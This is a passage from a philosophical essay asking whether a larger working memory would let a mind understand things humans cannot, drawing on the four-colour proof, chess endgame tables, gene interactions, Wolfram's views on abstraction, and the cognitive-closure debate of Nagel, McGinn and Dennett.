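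Many mathematicians still feel that the proof doesn't explain why the number is four. A larger working memory might not help with that. A mind that held all 633 arrangements at once would have 633 separate reasons, but no single explanation unless those reasons had something in common. If they did, that mind might be the first to notice it, and might then be able to explain it to people. One person working by hand can't practically check the proof, but that is mainly because people are slow, rather than because their working memory is small.

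Some chess wins have no known outline. Computers have tabulated the best play for every position with only a few pieces left by starting from checkmates and working backwards. In one ending, with a rook and a knight against two knights, the stronger side can take 262 moves to win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. A person with the table can play the win perfectly, and can verify any move by checking that every reply leads to a position one step closer to mate, but still can't say what the moves have in common.

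There may be a plan with so many conditions that people can't see it, which a mind with more working memory might understand. Or there may be only a very large number of facts about particular positions, with nothing more to understand. Nobody knows which is right, and we can't tell from the table alone.

### Hundreds of causes

A system with many causes isn't always hard to understand. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues linked about 12,000 common genetic differences to height. To a good approximation, their effects add up, so a person can go through them one at a time and keep a running total, just as one word was enough to keep track of any number of switches.

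The difficulty comes from interactions. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which makes 18 million pairs. Michael Costanzo and colleagues (2016) tested most of these pairs by disabling both genes at once, and found nearly a million in which the combined effect differed from what would be expected from the separate effects. Elena Kuzmin and colleagues (2018) estimated that there are about a hundred times as many interactions among groups of three genes. A biologist who checks genes only two at a time will miss these three-gene interactions.

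A simple model shows what a person can and can't work out on paper. It has 300 genes, each of which is on or off and switches according to the current state of three others. The rules fill 2,400 lines, eight for each gene. To find out what happens after 50 rounds, a person has to look up 15,000 lines, which takes about 42 hours at ten seconds each. To learn what happens when two genes are disabled, they have to repeat this for every possible pair. There are 44,850 pairs, so the work takes about 213 years. Testing every group of three takes about 21,000 years.

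No step involves more than four genes, so a person could work through the whole calculation one step at a time. But at the end they may know only that disabling genes 12 and 205 kills the cell. If the effect passed through a hundred other genes and depended on the state of each, they would have no short explanation for why the cell dies.

A summary often helps, because living things have parts that work largely on their own. Biologists can treat dozens of genes as "the response to heat" and forget about the details until that response affects something else. Herbert Simon pointed out in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that these are the systems people can understand. He added that people may largely fail to notice or understand any important systems that lack this structure.

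A mind that held all 300 genes would not necessarily do better. Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that in general the only way to find out what they will do is to follow their rules step by step. A larger mind would have to do that too, and would finish sooner only if it also worked faster. He thinks brains use "pockets of reducibility", which are regularities that let them skip steps. The heat response is one of these. He suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of them.

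So this candidate supports the fourth premise only if some regularities are much simpler than the whole system but still far too complicated for people. Suppose one depends on the states of 30 genes at once, in a way that no grouping simplifies. A computer might find it and print it on a page, and a person could apply it with a pencil. But a doctor who had to adjust a treatment every few minutes couldn't work through 30 conditions each time without making mistakes, and would have trouble seeing which change to try next. A mind that could use the regularity in one step would avoid both problems, and this practical difference in kind would come from working memory and not only from speed. Biology plausibly contains such regularities, although an example that people had fully worked out would probably be one they could simplify.

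### A concept with too many parts

People usually deal with complexity by inventing a concept. Wolfram sees concepts as a way of compressing the world, the way "big cats" covers lions, tigers and the rest. He notes that languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. New concepts build on old ones, as when mathematicians went from numbers to variables, then functions, then spaces of functions. He suspects a bigger brain could build further levels of abstraction.

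Wolfram's best evidence is his experience with the Wolfram Language, a programming language he has spent decades designing. One of its commands, NestList, applies an operation repeatedly and lists the results. For example, repeatedly doubling 3 gives the list 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. The command works on any operation, so people have to think about operations in general, not just numbers. Wolfram has found that people typically spend months or years getting used to particular cases, then pick up the general idea quite quickly. They can normally go up only one level of abstraction at a time.

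This is evidence that capacity matters, since Wolfram thinks that holding more cases in working memory might speed up the process, but also that people can manage with the capacity they have. He says that most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he understands them, and that ideas which once seemed obscure now need only education. He thinks the limits depend partly on education and partly on capacity, which is reasonable but hard to test from one designer's experience.

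Wolfram's example of an idea that nearly everyone fails to grasp, combinators, counts against the fourth premise. Combinators are a system of logic, more than a century old, in which even addition is a pattern of abstract symbols with no link to anything familiar. Wolfram suspects that no brain-like system of any size could grasp them, because they lead so quickly to irreducible computation. If he is right, a larger working memory wouldn't make them easy.

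Wolfram is more optimistic about analogies between distant subjects, such as applying an idea from relativity to evolution. Finding one requires knowing both subjects, and no human brain can now hold the basics of every subject. He says that bigger brains or AIs could do something here that is fundamentally beyond people. This limit applies to finding the analogy, because a person who knows a little about each subject can usually follow it once someone has explained it.

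A concept would stay out of reach only if people couldn't learn it in stages. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that students can't learn Newton's "force" and "mass" separately, because each gets part of its meaning from the law that connects them. That law relates only three concepts, force, mass and acceleration, which fit within the human limit. One can imagine fifty ideas connected in the same way, none of which makes sense without all the others.

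Even then, people might start with a rough version of each idea and use the others to correct it. For example, with the equations x = 10 − y/2 and y = 10 − x/2, someone who guesses that y is 0 gets x = 10, then y = 5, then x = 7.5, then y = 6.25, and gradually approaches the answer, which is about 6.67 for both. The person uses only one equation at a time, although neither number is right until the other is. The method fails if each number depends more strongly on the other. With x = 10 − 2y and y = 10 − 2x, the guesses get further from the answer each time.

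Scientists seem to learn connected ideas by successive correction, but nobody has shown that they could always do so. If fifty ideas made sense only together, and every partial version misled the learner, people would be in the position of an animal that can hold only two items and hears ABAB. They could write down the whole theory and use it to make correct predictions without ever understanding what it was about. Of the four candidates, this is the most promising for a practical difference in kind and the only one with much chance of being a strict one, but it is also the only one without a real example.

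### Truths closed to people

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. He supposed that these people could never understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof, though the equations would still be true. If one of them suspected that the world contained things none of them could understand, they would be right, even though nobody could give an example. Nagel thought that real people are probably in the same position.

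The story shows that something can be true even if nobody is able to think it, but not that there are truths adults can't think. It also assumes that the nine-year-olds would never come to understand what adults can. Real nine-year-olds can read, write and learn long multiplication. A civilisation of them, with paper and ten thousand years, might reach Maxwell's equations through steps that each of them could follow. They would also differ from adults in more than working memory.

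Colin McGinn went further and named particular problems that he thought people could never solve, including free will and how the brain produces consciousness. According to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017), he calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that thing, as a dog's can't lead it to understand electrons. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so regions of space too far away to observe don't count. It must also be permanent, so lack of time doesn't count either. Cognitive closure in this sense is close to a strict difference in kind.

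McGinn's explanation of the limit has little to do with working memory, though. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws that combine them, and that consciousness can't be understood in this way. If he is right, a machine that could combine a million elements at once couldn't understand consciousness either, for the same reason, so more working memory wouldn't help.

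Daniel Dennett rejected this kind of pessimism in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey can't understand questions about democracy and so isn't baffled by them, whereas people understand the questions about free will and consciousness well enough to be puzzled. He also borrowed the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences, and Dennett couldn't believe that an ordinary reader would find it incomprehensible.

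But a reader could understand every short sentence in a book without understanding the book. And if the truth doesn't fit into short sentences, even the best account written in them might not be very good. A question can also be much simpler than its answer. A child can understand what the four-colour theorem says, but nobody has taken in the whole of its proof.

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, where people can't produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, where they can produce the theory but never grasp it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is that the head spins when people think about consciousness, and Vlerick and Boudry object that this shows psychological closure at most. They also point out that people can grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A biologist who explains a disease with three genes when it depends on 30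 may feel that they understand it better than a colleague who has the right list.

With enough paper, people can write down and use any theory that a digital machine could, if they find it or the machine gives it to them. So a larger working memory could make a difference in principle only to what a mind can grasp. Whether it does depends on what grasping is, which Hills and Bourget dispute. If grasping is a set of abilities, a person with unlimited time could acquire them piece by piece, unless some concept can't be learned in stages.

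If grasping something means consciously experiencing all of it at once, thoughts strictly different in kind from human ones are easy to find, and they don't require fifty interdependent ideas. A conscious mind that could take in all 30 lines of an ordinary proof at once would have a thought that no human reader of that proof has ever had. Yet a human reader with enough time and paper could answer every question about the proof that this mind could.
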